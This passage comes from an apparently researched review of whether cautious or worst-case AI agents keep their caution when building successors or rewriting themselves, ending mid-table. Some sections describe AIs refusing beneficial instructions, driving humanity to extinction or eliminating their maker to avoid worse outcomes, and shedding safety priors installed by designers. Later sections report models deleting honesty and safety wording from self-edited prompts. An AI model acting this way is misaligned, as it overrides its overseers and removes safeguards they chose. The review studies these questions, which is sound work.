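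The hopeful Bayesian doesn't earn this kind of trust. If a builder with even odds learns that the hopeful Bayesian expects 0.925 from matching the coin, the builder still expects 0.625, because the higher figure comes from a different prior, not evidence. The builder might let the hopeful Bayesian play this game, but wouldn't delegate every decision to it.

Another kind of pessimist would choose the copy even for the original game. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a decision-maker that minimizes its worst-case *regret*, the gap between what it gets and what it could have got if it had known the truth. In the guessing game, the most anyone can expect is 1 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The regret is therefore $q/2$ in COPY and $0.5-q/2$ in REVERSE HEADS, and the larger of the two is smallest when $q$ is 0.5, which is what the copy uses. The advance plan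 sets $q$ to 0.75 to make up for the lower earnings in REVERSE HEADS after tails, but regret compares each result with the best one possible in the same game, so those lower earnings cancel out.

### When waiting is the worst case

Sometimes being careful causes the worst result. Suppose the chemical plant has a batch of material worth 1 that is starting to spoil. It loses either 0.02 or 0.15 of its original value every hour, and the builder doesn't know which. A copy of the builder would need five hours to check its plan against every world-model. A quick controller that maximizes expected utility under a single best guess would need only one hour, but it would waste a further 0.2 because its methods are cruder. The builder can also leave the batch for the next shift, ten hours later.

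| Choice | Value if the batch spoils slowly | Value if it spoils fast | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a copy | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Build the quick controller | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Do nothing | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The worst-case builder chooses the quick controller, the least cautious design available. An expected-utility maximizer would choose it only if it assigned fast spoilage a probability above about 0.23, and would otherwise build the slow, careful copy. In this example, the worst-case rule makes the builder more willing to build a successor that lacks the rule.

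The example depends on the copy always taking five hours. A copy that could decide how long to think would notice the danger too, and might avoid much of the loss by stopping early. The builder has a reason to drop the rule only if applying it is unavoidably slow, or if the copy would do something the builder doesn't want, as in the guessing game.

Caution can also favour drastic action when doing nothing leaves a catastrophe possible. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) discusses this problem while proposing to train AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that a misaligned AI would prefer a small, reliable payment to a risky rebellion. A risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good, because it slightly raised the risk of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent something worse.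 A builder with these priorities could want a successor powerful enough to rule out the catastrophe.

Forethought replies that a risk-averse AI values softening a catastrophe almost as much as preventing it, and could use its payments to soften one. Suppose obeying an instruction multiplies the risk of catastrophe by $k$, and the AI thinks there is a probability $p$ that, if a catastrophe happens, it will already have been able to spend its payment. Obeying then multiplies the risk of an unsoftened catastrophe by $k(1-p)$, so the AI obeys if this is below 1. If $p$ is 0.9, it will tolerate almost a tenfold increase in risk. But if the initial risk is very low, an instruction could easily multiply it by a thousand, and the AI would then obey only if $p$ were above 0.999. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximizing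 welfare.

### Will the successor work as designed?

The worst-case builder chose the quick controller because it assumed that the controller would work. If its set of world-models also included one in which the controller has a fault and ruins the batch, the controller's guarantee would fall from 0.65 to 0. The builder would then prefer a copy of itself, which still guarantees 0.25 if the builder trusts its own code. Testing may not remove this doubt, because the set could include a world-model in which the fault appears only on real batches.

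As with the meteor in the earlier example, the doubt has a much smaller effect if the builder gives it a probability instead of putting it in the set. If the probability of a fault is $m$, the quick controller is worth $0.65(1-m)$, and the builder still prefers it to the copy if $m$ is below about 0.62. But if the set also includes a model in which the copy has a fault, all three choices in the table guarantee 0.

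It may be hard for the builder to rule out such faults by reasoning. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses *Vingean reflection*, in which an agent plans to some level of detail and trusts its later self to work out the rest. Agents that trust their later selves because they trust the output of their own reasoning are inconsistent, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. Those that trust their later selves without a reason tend to be consistent, but they can postpone a task forever because they will always have time to do it later. The known positive results cover only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers.

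*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) models self-improvement as a loop in which a gate accepts or rejects each proposed update. If the loop is unbounded, no gate can guarantee both reliability and progress in every case. Designers can recover these guarantees by limiting the loop to a finite number of proposals and bounding the evaluation of each. A builder that chose from a short list of simple controllers might therefore be able to rule out faults that it couldn't rule out for an open-ended design.

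A successor could also work well but pursue the wrong goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI has much the same reasons to fear a more capable successor as people do. Giving the successor a copy of its own objective might not help. If a paperclip-making AI gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, a successor with the same objective will get credit only for its own clips. The more capable successor would then gain by getting rid of its maker, which competes with it for steel.

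According to Salib, whether an AI acts on this fear depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the danger and aligning the result. An AI that could improve itself before it could recognize the danger might do so. Salib gives reasons to think safer orders are more likely. For a worst-case agent, recognizing the danger means having a world-model in which the successor turns against it, and a single such model can be enough to stop the agent from building that successor.

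But competition can make not building look worse than building. Suppose two companies' agents must each decide whether to build a more capable successor. Each values the outcome at 0.8 if neither builds and 0.4 if both do. If only one builds, the builder gets 0.6 and the other gets 0.1. Each agent would prefer that neither built, but not building guarantees only 0.1 while building guarantees 0.4, so two worst-case agents both build. An expected-utility maximizer would hold back if it thought the other was more than 60% likely to do the same.

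Salib recognizes that an arms race could lead to self-improvement that no individual AI wants, but cites work in algorithmic game theory suggesting that AIs could cooperate more easily than people can. If each agent could verify that the other wouldn't build, it could discard the models in which it is left behind, and holding back would guarantee it 0.8.

A builder that distrusts its successor can also restrict what the successor may do. He and colleagues study a decision-maker that relies on a biased but better-informed agent. The rule that minimizes worst-case regret lets the agent either keep a default action or choose freely from an interval separated from the default by a gap, so it can make a substantial change but not a slight one. The limits of the interval are partly random, to balance regret across possible situations.

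*Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) analyses a similar problem for a decision-maker that maximizes its lowest expected payoff over all possible distributions of circumstances. Adding some randomness to the final action lets this decision-maker respond more freely to what the agent knows while keeping the average action closer to what the decision-maker wants. A worst-case builder might therefore accept a bolder successor under similar limits, although they won't help if a fault lets the successor ignore them.

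### A hundred small bets

One participant in an online discussion argued that an AI's risk aversion probably wouldn't survive its choice of a successor. Choosing a successor, on this argument, is like choosing a policy, and an agent can be averse to a single risk without being averse to a policy of taking many. Suppose a button in a casino wins a dollar with probability 0.6 and loses a dollar otherwise. A cautious gambler might refuse to press it once but happily build a machine to press it a hundred times, because a hundred presses have an expected profit of $20 and less than a 2% chance of an overall loss.

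Another participant replied that the AI would already apply its risk aversion to whole policies, including a plan to press the button a hundred times itself, so it would gain nothing by building the machine. The first participant was unsure how to apply this to an agent that cannot foresee everything its policy will do. They suspected such an agent might end up with an odd way of updating that favoured the probabilities it had when it decided to modify itself. The program that carries out the advance plan in the guessing game is a bit like this, since it acts on what the builder knew before the toss.

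Some kinds of caution avoid the conflict altogether. Forethought recommends training AIs towards *constant absolute risk aversion*, under which the utility of wealth $w$ is

$$u(w)=1-e^{-\alpha w}$$

where a higher $\alpha$ means more caution. An agent with this utility function that refuses each of several independent gambles will also refuse them all together. With wealth in dollars and an $\alpha$ of 0.5, one press of the button is as bad as a certain loss of about 5 cents, and a hundred presses are as bad as a certain loss of $4.63. The agent won't press the button or build a machine to do so. It is an expected-utility maximizer whose caution lies in its utility function, so its reasons for keeping that function are the same as for any other goal.

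For a worst-case agent, the benefit of combining bets depends on whether the same world-model is worst for every bet. If the button's chance of winning could be as low as 0.45 on every press, one press has a worst-case value of minus 10 cents and a hundred have a worst-case value of minus $10, so combining them doesn't help. Sir Percy's bets on heads and tails have different worst-case models, so although each bet alone has a worst-case value of minus 6 cents, together they guarantee a gain of 10 cents. He would prefer a successor that accepts both bets to one that judges each bet alone and refuses both.

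The participant who defended policy-level caution also suggested making an AI cautious about how much its choice could worsen things compared with doing nothing. At the plant, where doing nothing means leaving the batch for the next shift, this would change the builder's choice to the copy. The copy does better than doing nothing in both cases, by at least 0.10, while the quick controller does 0.02 worse if the batch spoils slowly.

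However, this standard depends on what counts as doing nothing. If an engineer has already assigned the batch to the quick controller, doing nothing means letting that controller continue. Switching to the copy would then gain 0.12 if the batch spoils slowly but lose 0.40 if it spoils fast, so the builder would keep the quick controller it would otherwise have rejected. The same participant wondered whether an agent with such shifting preferences might be more likely to modify itself or build a successor to make them consistent.

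## Could reflection on its reasons lead an agent to abandon pessimism?

An agent might drop its worst-case rule because applying the rule leads it to do so. The worst-case builder in the guessing game did this when it appointed a program that never searches for a worst case, because the program had a better guarantee than a copy of the builder. The rule's justification might also fail. Suppose the plant's engineers installed the rule because they feared a saboteur, and the agent later learns that there never was one. A person in this position might stop planning for the worst, but the agent can do the same only if it can judge its rule by some standard other than the rule itself.

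### Judging a standard from the inside

David Lewis (1971), in *Immodest Inductive Methods*, called a method of forming beliefs *immodest* if, by its own estimate, no rival method is more accurate. Anyone who trusts a method that fails this test should switch to a rival that the method rates as more accurate. Lewis compared this to reading in Consumer Bulletin that Consumer Reports is the better buy. But he thought passing the test doesn't prove much, because immodesty is "too easy to come by". Agents with pessimistic priors and agents with optimistic priors both pass on the usual measures of accuracy.

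An agent can give up a standard that approves of itself only if it treats the standard as possibly wrong and has another standard that can overrule it. If the plant's agent decides whether to edit itself only by comparing worst cases, and the faulty model is still in its set, then understanding that there is no saboteur won't change its decision.

People usually have several standards that can conflict. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky points out that believers who lose their faith notice, while still believing, that their prayers go unanswered, without first emptying their minds and starting again. He recommends using the mind one has to question every principle, and changing any that fails one's own examination.

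But some minds would never find the fault. Yudkowsky imagines beings who think that the more often something happens, the less likely it is to happen again. When someone asks why they keep using a prior that never works, they answer that it has never worked before. A pessimist could have a similar prior. If the plant's agent believed it had a limited number of safe days, a thousand uneventful days would make it more afraid.

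### The Game of Drawers

In *Knightian uncertainty*, Soares argues that the worst-case rule does not even make an agent cautious. In his Game of Drawers, an agent has to open drawer A or drawer B without knowing which of two boxes it faces.

| Box | Drawer A | Expected value of A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,300 | $3 | Gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,500 | $5 | Gain $10 |

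Suppose money again stands in for utility, and the agent has no probabilities for the boxes but accepts the odds inside them. Box 1 is worse for either drawer, so the agent compares the drawers' expected values in that box, $3 for A and $2 for B. It opens drawer A, which loses $1,000 99% of the time. Soares expects most people to choose drawer B. An expected-utility maximizer would also choose B, unless it thought Box 1 was more than five times as likely as Box 2.

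The agent guards against facing the worse box but gambles freely on what is inside. If it put every doubt into its set, it would refuse any gamble it could lose, so it has to draw a line. Soares thinks any line is arbitrary. In his view, all the uncertainty is in the agent's head. To treat part of it differently, the agent must act as if that part were in the world, either under a hostile power's control, as Perry believes, or made up of real worlds, as Caul believes.

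The line can also move for no good reason. In the earlier tennis match, one of the two players, Anabel or Zara, would win 99 times in 100, but the agent didn't know which. If a bookmaker offered odds of a billion to one on either player, a one-dollar bet would have a worst-case expected value of about $10 million. Suppose the match is now over, and a trusted friend gives the agent a complicated logical sentence that is true if and only if Anabel won. The agent hasn't worked out whether the sentence is true, but it may reason that the probability that Anabel won must now be 0 or 1, and put both in its set. The worst case for a bet on either player is then a certain loss, so the agent refuses the billion-to-one odds on both, although it has learned nothing about who won.

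The agent could avoid the objection by tossing a fair coin to pick the player, but only if it could commit to the result. Its worst case would then be an expected gain of about $500 million.

### Caution in the utilities

Soares thinks caution should be built into the utilities. He would take a guaranteed $100 over a gamble on a thousand-sided die that loses him $898 on a roll of 1 and pays him $101 on any other roll, even though the gamble is worth a tenth of a cent more on average. If the numbers measured utility instead of dollars, he would take the gamble, because they would already include how bad it feels to lose.

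He would also refuse to pay $1,000,000 for a bet that returns $2,000,001 if a coin lands heads, and refuse the same bet on tails, but he would accept both together for a certain profit of $1. Sir Percy chooses the same way, and so will an expected-utility maximizer if losing a million dollars hurts more than winning a million helps.

Expressing caution through utilities doesn't replace everything the worst-case rule does. An agent with Soares's kind of caution treats a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias alike if it gives heads a probability of one half for both, but its designers may want it to be more careful with the unknown coin. Soares accepts that the worst-case rule can be a useful habit for people, who are overconfident and rarely face bets with payoffs in utility.

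### Does anything force the worst case?

Kosoy's defense of worst-case reasoning starts from the problem that an agent simpler than its world may have no hypothesis that fits the world exactly. This problem motivates infra-Bayesianism, but Soares's examples leave it out.

In an online discussion of infra-Bayesianism, Shah doubted that this forces anyone to use the worst case. Human risk aversion looks quite different from literal worst-case reasoning, and Shah suspected that many other rules, perhaps even best-case reasoning, would give the same results. Kosoy replied that worst-case reasoning provides guarantees and that best-case reasoning provides nothing comparable. If the agent can learn its class of hypotheses and is patient enough, then whenever the world satisfies one of them, the agent will get at least roughly the expected utility that hypothesis implies.

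To see why, suppose a true hypothesis specifies that every second digit in a sequence is 0 and leaves the others open. The agent can bet on any digit, winning 1 if it is right and losing 2 if it is wrong. Over ten digits, a worst-case agent bets only on the five it can predict and is certain to win 5. A best-case agent bets on all ten because it hopes to win 10, but it could lose 5 overall.

Shah accepted the point about guarantees, but it doesn't cover every way infra-Bayesians use the worst case. In problems where someone predicts the agent's choice, infra-Bayesians attach an enormous reward to any wrong prediction, so that a worst-case agent can ignore the possibility of one. Shah asked whether a best-case agent would behave the same way if wrong predictions carried an enormous penalty instead, and Kosoy agreed that it would.

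Shah also wondered what determines the agent's set. Suppose the agent slightly suspects that the open digits are more often 1 than 0. Under ordinary risk aversion, it might place a small bet on them, while under complete ignorance it would place none. Shah thought that facts about the world should settle which set is right, and worried that theorists were choosing sets to fit the behaviour they wanted. Another participant answered that the agent can consider both hypotheses, bet on the open digits occasionally and stop if it keeps losing.

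The tennis example is also much weaker against an agent that gives probabilities to several hypotheses. Such an agent accepts the bet if it gives a probability of more than about two in a billion to the hypothesis that each player was equally likely to win. This reply works less well for the Game of Drawers, because Kosoy's guarantees concern expected utility, and drawer A guarantees an expected $3 while drawer B guarantees $2. Someone who dislikes choosing drawer A needs different utilities, as Soares recommends, and can then apply either rule to them.

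### Which objections reach the agent?

Soares's arguments are mostly for people who are still choosing a rule. An agent that already uses the worst-case rule values drawer A above drawer B and sees no mistake in doing so. Soares would also ask it why it isn't rich, since he has made money on coin bets that it refused. But the agent wasn't trying to maximize its average winnings. His success can affect its choices only by giving it evidence that changes its set.

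The tennis example does give the agent a reason to change, because the agent fails by its own standard. Before the match, it would have valued a plan to bet afterwards at about $10 million in the worst case. It would therefore want to stop its later self from widening the set to include 0 and 1. That is a reason to fix how it revises its set, but no reason to stop using the worst case.

The charge that the set is arbitrary looks more threatening, because the rule takes the set as given and can't justify it. Suppose the agent comes to doubt its set and thinks that any of several sets $M_1, M_2, \dots$ might be the right one. If it handles this doubt by its usual rule, it values a policy at

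$$\min_i\ \min_{\nu\in M_i}E_\nu^\pi[U]=\min_{\nu\in M_1\cup M_2\cup\cdots}E_\nu^\pi[U]$$

Each additional set can lower this value but never raise it. An agent that questions its pessimism in this way may therefore become more pessimistic. Its doubts could make it less cautious only if it assigned probabilities to the sets.

An agent could still act on Soares's arguments if its designers had given it a further standard for judging its decision rule. For instance, they could build it to adopt whatever rule people would endorse after reflection, as a commenter suggested to Yudkowsky. Such an agent would abandon its worst-case rule if it expected people to side with Soares, and keep it if it expected them to side with Kosoy.

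### A prior chosen for safety

A prior is easier to criticize than a decision rule, because it consists of beliefs about the world. The agent described earlier gave a venture a 0.4 probability of harm and abstained. It might later learn that its designers' best estimate was 0.1, and that they installed 0.4 because they preferred an agent that misses good ventures to one that joins bad ones. If it adopted their estimate, it would value joining at 0.4 and join.

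An agent that thinks its designers are well informed can treat their estimate as evidence and condition on it. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) that a prior's origin can discredit it even when the origin carries no such evidence. For example, if people learned that their conviction that fleas sing came only from an experimenter adjusting their brains, it might well be irrational for them to keep it.

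In standard models, everyone knows everyone's prior for certain, so nobody can reason about how a prior might have been different. Hanson therefore adds a *pre-prior* $q$, which gives probabilities to combinations of facts about the world and priors that the agent might have received. An agent is *pre-rational* if, for every event $E$ and every prior $p$ it might have received,

$$q(E\mid p)=p(E)$$

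The agent's prior must be what it would get by starting from the pre-prior and learning which prior it had received. (Hanson's full condition also includes other agents' priors.)

Suppose the designers could have set the prior probability of harm to either 0.4 or 0.1, and chose 0.4 because their insurer demanded it. The condition requires the pre-prior to give harm a probability of 0.4 if they installed the cautious prior and 0.1 if they installed the other. But if the insurer's demand had nothing to do with how dangerous the venture was, the two probabilities must be equal, so no pre-prior can meet both requirements. Wei Dai's *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality* makes the same argument about an AI whose programmer tosses one coin to decide how optimistic the AI will be about another.

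To be pre-rational, the agent would have to believe that its prior tracks the truth. For example, if the designers were equally likely to install either prior, the agent would have to believe they were twice as likely to choose the cautious one when the venture was harmful as when it was benign. Hanson applies this to people who inherit a gene for optimism or pessimism. Genes don't vary between siblings according to how dangerous the world is, so he thinks people who know this shouldn't let their priors depend on which gene they inherited.

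The agent can learn its designers' motive without violating the condition. If they would have installed a 0.4 probability of harm in any circumstances, the agent's pre-prior only needs to give harm the same probability. The conflict arises when the agent recognizes that it could have had a different prior in a world that was no safer.

### What should the agent do about it?

In reply to Wei Dai, Hanson suggested that an agent with a reasonable pre-prior should change its prior to match. But the pessimist would naturally build its pre-prior from its current beliefs, including the 0.4, so the correction would return 0.4, just as it would return 0.1 for an agent with the other prior. Wei Dai complained that Hanson had defined pre-rationality without explaining how to achieve it. Hanson answered in a comment on Demski's *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* that he was proposing one constraint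 on rationality and couldn't be expected to supply a method that works from any starting point.

Yudkowsky questioned the pre-rationality constraint in the discussion of *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality*. In one example, a lottery gives an AI construction kit to Rational Riana, whose AI believes that any ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. If Superstitious Sally had won the kit, her AI would have believed that her next ticket had a 1 in 10 chance. Yudkowsky saw no reason for Riana's AI to adjust its estimate towards the mistaken one that Sally's AI would have had. Hanson agreed that Riana's AI isn't pre-rational by his definition, but his main target was disagreement among people who accept that none of them is crazy. A pessimistic agent could defend its pessimism as Yudkowsky defended Riana's AI, by regarding the optimistic agent it might have been as mistaken.

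Demski finds Hanson's intuition persuasive but doubts that the condition could motivate an agent that has no pre-prior. He suggests that designers could instead prepare an agent to repair itself, for example by restoring its beliefs when it finds evidence that a cosmic ray has altered its memory. Such an agent might treat a prior installed for safety as damage, depending on how its designers had defined damage.

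Another proposal is for agents to average their priors. Wei Dai suggested that the optimistic and pessimistic versions of an AI could each reason that the other would mirror its choice, and so both move to a probability of 0.5. A participant in the discussion of Demski's essay asked what averaging would achieve if everyone's prior came from rolling a die and dividing by ten. The average is 0.35, and adopting it reduces the expected squared error by about 0.03, because it removes the random part of the error. But averaging doesn't remove a pessimistic bias that designers chose for safety, because if they give a thousand agents the same prior of 0.4, the average is still 0.4.

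### Treating the prior as one's own

*Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, describes agents that revise their priors when they become aware of new possibilities, then use the revised priors to reconsider their earlier commitments. A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* adds that such an agent could also revise its prior by reflecting on the principles for setting priors. The agent would discard the designers' 0.4 if it concluded that a prior should be as accurate as possible, but might keep that number if it concluded that safety is a legitimate reason for choosing a prior.

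An agent that treats its prior as simply its own doesn't ask this question. It accepts as a historical fact that its designers wanted safety, and uses its present prior to work out what follows. Unless the designers' estimate counts as evidence about the venture under that prior, the agent keeps giving harm a probability of 0.4. It can also point out that any replacement prior would have an origin too.

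Designers who install false pessimism for safety therefore depend on the agent either having this attitude or sharing their reasons. They could instead give the agent their honest estimate and put the caution in its utilities. With a probability of harm of 0.1, the agent abstains if it values harm below −9 instead of at −5. Wei Dai argued in *Reflections on Prerationality* that Hanson's reasoning should apply to utilities as well, and took this as a sign that the reasoning was flawed. Hanson replied that beliefs are about the world while values are about the agent, so values can reasonably differ even when the world is the same. On that view, learning why its designers chose that value for harm would give the agent no reason to change it. But the designers had to know how likely the harm was and how bad it would be to choose the value, and pessimism was attractive because it seemed to work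 for harms nobody had thought of.

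## What have experiments on pessimistic or self-revising AI systems found?

Experimenters have built pessimistic agents and have let language models rewrite their own instructions, but have rarely combined the two. The clearly pessimistic systems could not change themselves, and most of the self-modifying systems had no specified attitude to risk.

### A worst-case agent facing a trap

Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent mainly on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly pulls one of several levers, called arms, for a reward. In one test, arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism may pick new probabilities at every step. The agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, and would keep doing so no matter how well arm 1 had paid.

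The agent pulls arm 2, which can earn at most 0.3 less per step than arm 1. A Bayesian who pulls arm 1 has a worse worst case, because arm 1 can earn 0.5 less than arm 2. But each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2.

The agent could learn in another test, the trap bandit. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is better, but not to whether the world is safe or risky. It takes the worst case over those two possibilities. The Bayesian agents assign a probability to the risky world too. Regret here is how much less reward an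 agent gets than one that knows the true world.

| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that believes 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that believes 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that believes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The pessimistic agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In the mostly safe setting, it had a high regret of 39.6. Choosing the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so this is equivalent to 99 such choices. The agent learned which arm gave more reward and then avoided it, because in a risky world that arm would have the trap. This also kept it from finding out whether there was a trap.

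Aryal and colleagues also ran the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to what it expects the agent to choose. The agent chose optimally at every level of predictor accuracy, but it knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance. In all these tests it could choose only arms or boxes, so it had no action that would change its decision rule, its set of models or the program that made its next choice.

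In an earlier study, *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, Buening et al. placed the pessimism in the prior. They looked for exact or approximate worst-case priors in several learning problems. Policies built on these priors were more robust than policies built on a uniform prior. The worst-case prior differed from one setting to another, as it did in Sir Percy's bets.

### A penalty on unfamiliar answers

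Pessimism can also sit outside the model that does the work. In *best-of-N sampling*, a language model writes $N$ answers to a question, a second model called a reward model scores them, and a selection program returns the answer with the highest score. With a large $N$, the program often finds answers that score well because of flaws in the reward model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, reduce this problem by subtracting a penalty for unfamiliarity:

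$$\text{cautious score}=\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to question $x$, and $T$ is the reward model's internal representation of that answer. $P$ is a small network trained to predict $T$ on typical answers. It predicts badly on unusual answers, so its error serves as a measure of uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets how much that uncertainty counts. The selection program therefore uses a low estimate of each answer's quality, which resembles applying a worst-case rule to one answer at a time.

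Yu and colleagues used a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to generate up to 512 answers per question. They trained $P$ only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then tested it on GSM8K, on the harder problems in MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, which is mostly non-mathematical. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any $N$, followed by the accuracy at $N = 512$.

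| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three tests, and on the two unfamiliar ones the program did best without the reward model. The penalty partly detects unusual formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th, probably because it lacked the required layout.

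A more capable predictor made the caution less effective. The larger versions of $P$ reproduced the reward model's representations more closely, but accuracy at 512 answers was 78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82% for the smaller versions. Yu and colleagues explain that a predictor can become so good at reconstructing unfamiliar answers that it no longer flags them as unfamiliar. A system that measures danger by its own prediction error could therefore become less cautious as it improves, even if its formula stays the same.

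The language model doesn't become pessimistic. It writes the same answers whether or not the program applies the penalty, and setting $\lambda$ to 0 restores ordinary best-of-N sampling. How long the caution lasts depends on who controls the selection program. If the language model could edit that program, this method would give it no incentive to keep the penalty.

### Training in an adversary's world

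Cohen's *Safety cases for Pessimism* moves the pessimism into training. It develops his earlier suggestion of approximating the worst case with an adversary, in two loops:

1. The agent acts in the real world and collects observations and rewards.
2. An adversary learns a world-model from these data. The model must fit almost as well as the best one available, but within that limit the adversary makes the agent's rewards as low as possible.
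3. The agent trains inside the adversary's world-model, then returns to the real world to collect more data.

Giving the adversary more room to choose badly fitting models makes the agent more pessimistic.

Cohen's main example is lying. Suppose the designers supply data in which every lie received the minimum reward. The most likely world-model might predict punishment only for lies that people can recognize, but the adversary can choose a model in which all lies are punished, since it fits the same data. An agent training in that model can try lies too subtle for any human to catch, and it is punished for them. The agent is therefore trained on novel actions, which Cohen considers the main advantage over methods that rely on good behaviour carrying over to new situations.

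If the adversary can find a plausible way for every action to end badly, the agent can't act. Cohen suggests adding data showing that some actions are fine, using less pessimism, or being pessimistic only about selected questions. For instance, an agent might assume the worst about whether a statement is a lie, but not about whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. He considers it a graceful failure if the agent is too cautious to be useful. Cohen offers a safety argument for the proposal but no experiment.

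It also leaves open what kind of agent the training would produce. The agent might learn to calculate worst cases, maximize expected reward using the adversary's pessimistic beliefs, or acquire a set of careful habits. All three kinds of agent could behave identically in the adversary's world but respond differently to a chance to modify themselves. An agent with pessimistic beliefs would have the reasons given earlier to keep its prior, while one with habits might not evaluate the change at all. Designers could try to cover this case by supplying data in which unauthorized edits always led to the minimum reward, so that the agent could try subtler edits in the adversary's world and be punished for those too. This would train it to avoid the edits whether or not it reasoned pessimistically.

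### What did early tests of instability measure?

Lucassen and colleagues were concerned that an AI system working on long tasks, which must learn to step back from plans that aren't working, might do this so generally that it also reconsidered commitments its designers wanted it to keep. If the system would reject those commitments once it examined them, it would behave well only until then.

Lucassen and colleagues tested both parts of this idea on models that are now old. To study stepping back, they gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 quadratic equations that were meant to need a method other than factoring, but told the models to start by factoring. They interrupted the written reasoning at intervals to ask whether the model should change its approach. GPT-4 became more likely to answer yes shortly before it switched, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not. The results varied considerably with the wording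 of the question, and the researchers had no good way to choose among the wordings.

Researchers studying what they call preference instability, meaning a willingness to revise preferences, asked language models which of two cards they would rather have in the game Dominion. They looked for cycles, such as preferring a first card to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, then asked whether the model wanted to remove each cycle. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo, but always chose to remove them under all six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept them. GPT-4's preferences were therefore more unstable by this definition, even though they were more consistent.

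This is weak evidence about pessimism. A cycle is a defect by most standards, including those of someone trying to win at Dominion. The worst-case rule never produces cycles because it gives every policy a number, so a model could eliminate all its cycles and keep the rule. The models also only answered a question about changing their preferences and didn't change anything.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures a different kind of stability. It reports that newer models' attitudes to risk depend less on irrelevant details of a scenario. It tentatively suggests that a model is stable when the scenario lets it commit to a single norm, whether or not that norm is maximizing expected value. When several norms seem to apply, small changes in wording can change which one the model follows.

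Language models were more risk-averse when they saw a gamble and a sure payment separately, or had to answer without reasoning first. Both conditions make it harder to calculate the gamble's expected value and compare it with the payment. Some of their apparent caution may disappear when they can make this comparison, but the results don't show whether models would choose to remove it.

### Models that rewrite their instructions

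Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six language models edit their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each of the 54 runs began with an empty prompt and instructions for the model to make itself happier, make itself better, or do whatever it liked. The model could draft a new prompt, test it in conversations, adopt it and repeat the process, normally for up to 20 rounds, or declare that it had finished.

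Whether the revising stopped depended mainly on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in all 18 of their runs, usually within a few rounds. GPT-4o did so in only one of nine. When Stroganov extended one of its other runs, it was still revising after 101 rounds.

The new prompts varied in how much caution they expressed. Each Claude model and GPT-5.1 included acknowledging uncertainty as a value in six to nine of their nine runs, while GPT-4o, Grok-4 and Gemini-3 Pro each did so in only one. Some models included safety as a value, but the Claude models usually treated it as an operating rule. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model dropped words about honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty from an earlier prompt. One Claude Sonnet run began with a 269-word prompt that included "Embracing Uncertainty" and ended with "Truth over performance. Curiosity as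 pleasure. Thinking together."

A model that removes cautious wording from its prompt may still be cautious, because the edits left the underlying model unchanged. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any self-written prompt, each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. Cautious wording that remains in a prompt is also weak evidence that the model will act cautiously. In a blind comparison of answers produced before and after 20 of GPT-4o's revisions, the judge could not reliably tell any pair apart.

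The models were often poor judges of their successors. GPT-5.1 had adopted every change as an improvement, but its earlier version won eight of 18 comparisons, the later one won three, and the two were indistinguishable in the other seven. In the 631 notes they wrote about their improvements, the models never mentioned that a difference between two test answers might be due to chance. An agent this careless could discard a cautious rule that it would have kept after an accurate comparison.

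Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, started with a cautious agent whose self-description told it to reason carefully and acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description that favoured quick, decisive answers, let the agent store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence, and then restored the original description. Another model scored the agent on five ambiguous tasks, such as deciding whether to install an urgent software fix.

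| Condition | Awareness of uncertainty | Decisive style |
|---|---|---|
| Careful description, no memories | 7.0 | 2.0 |
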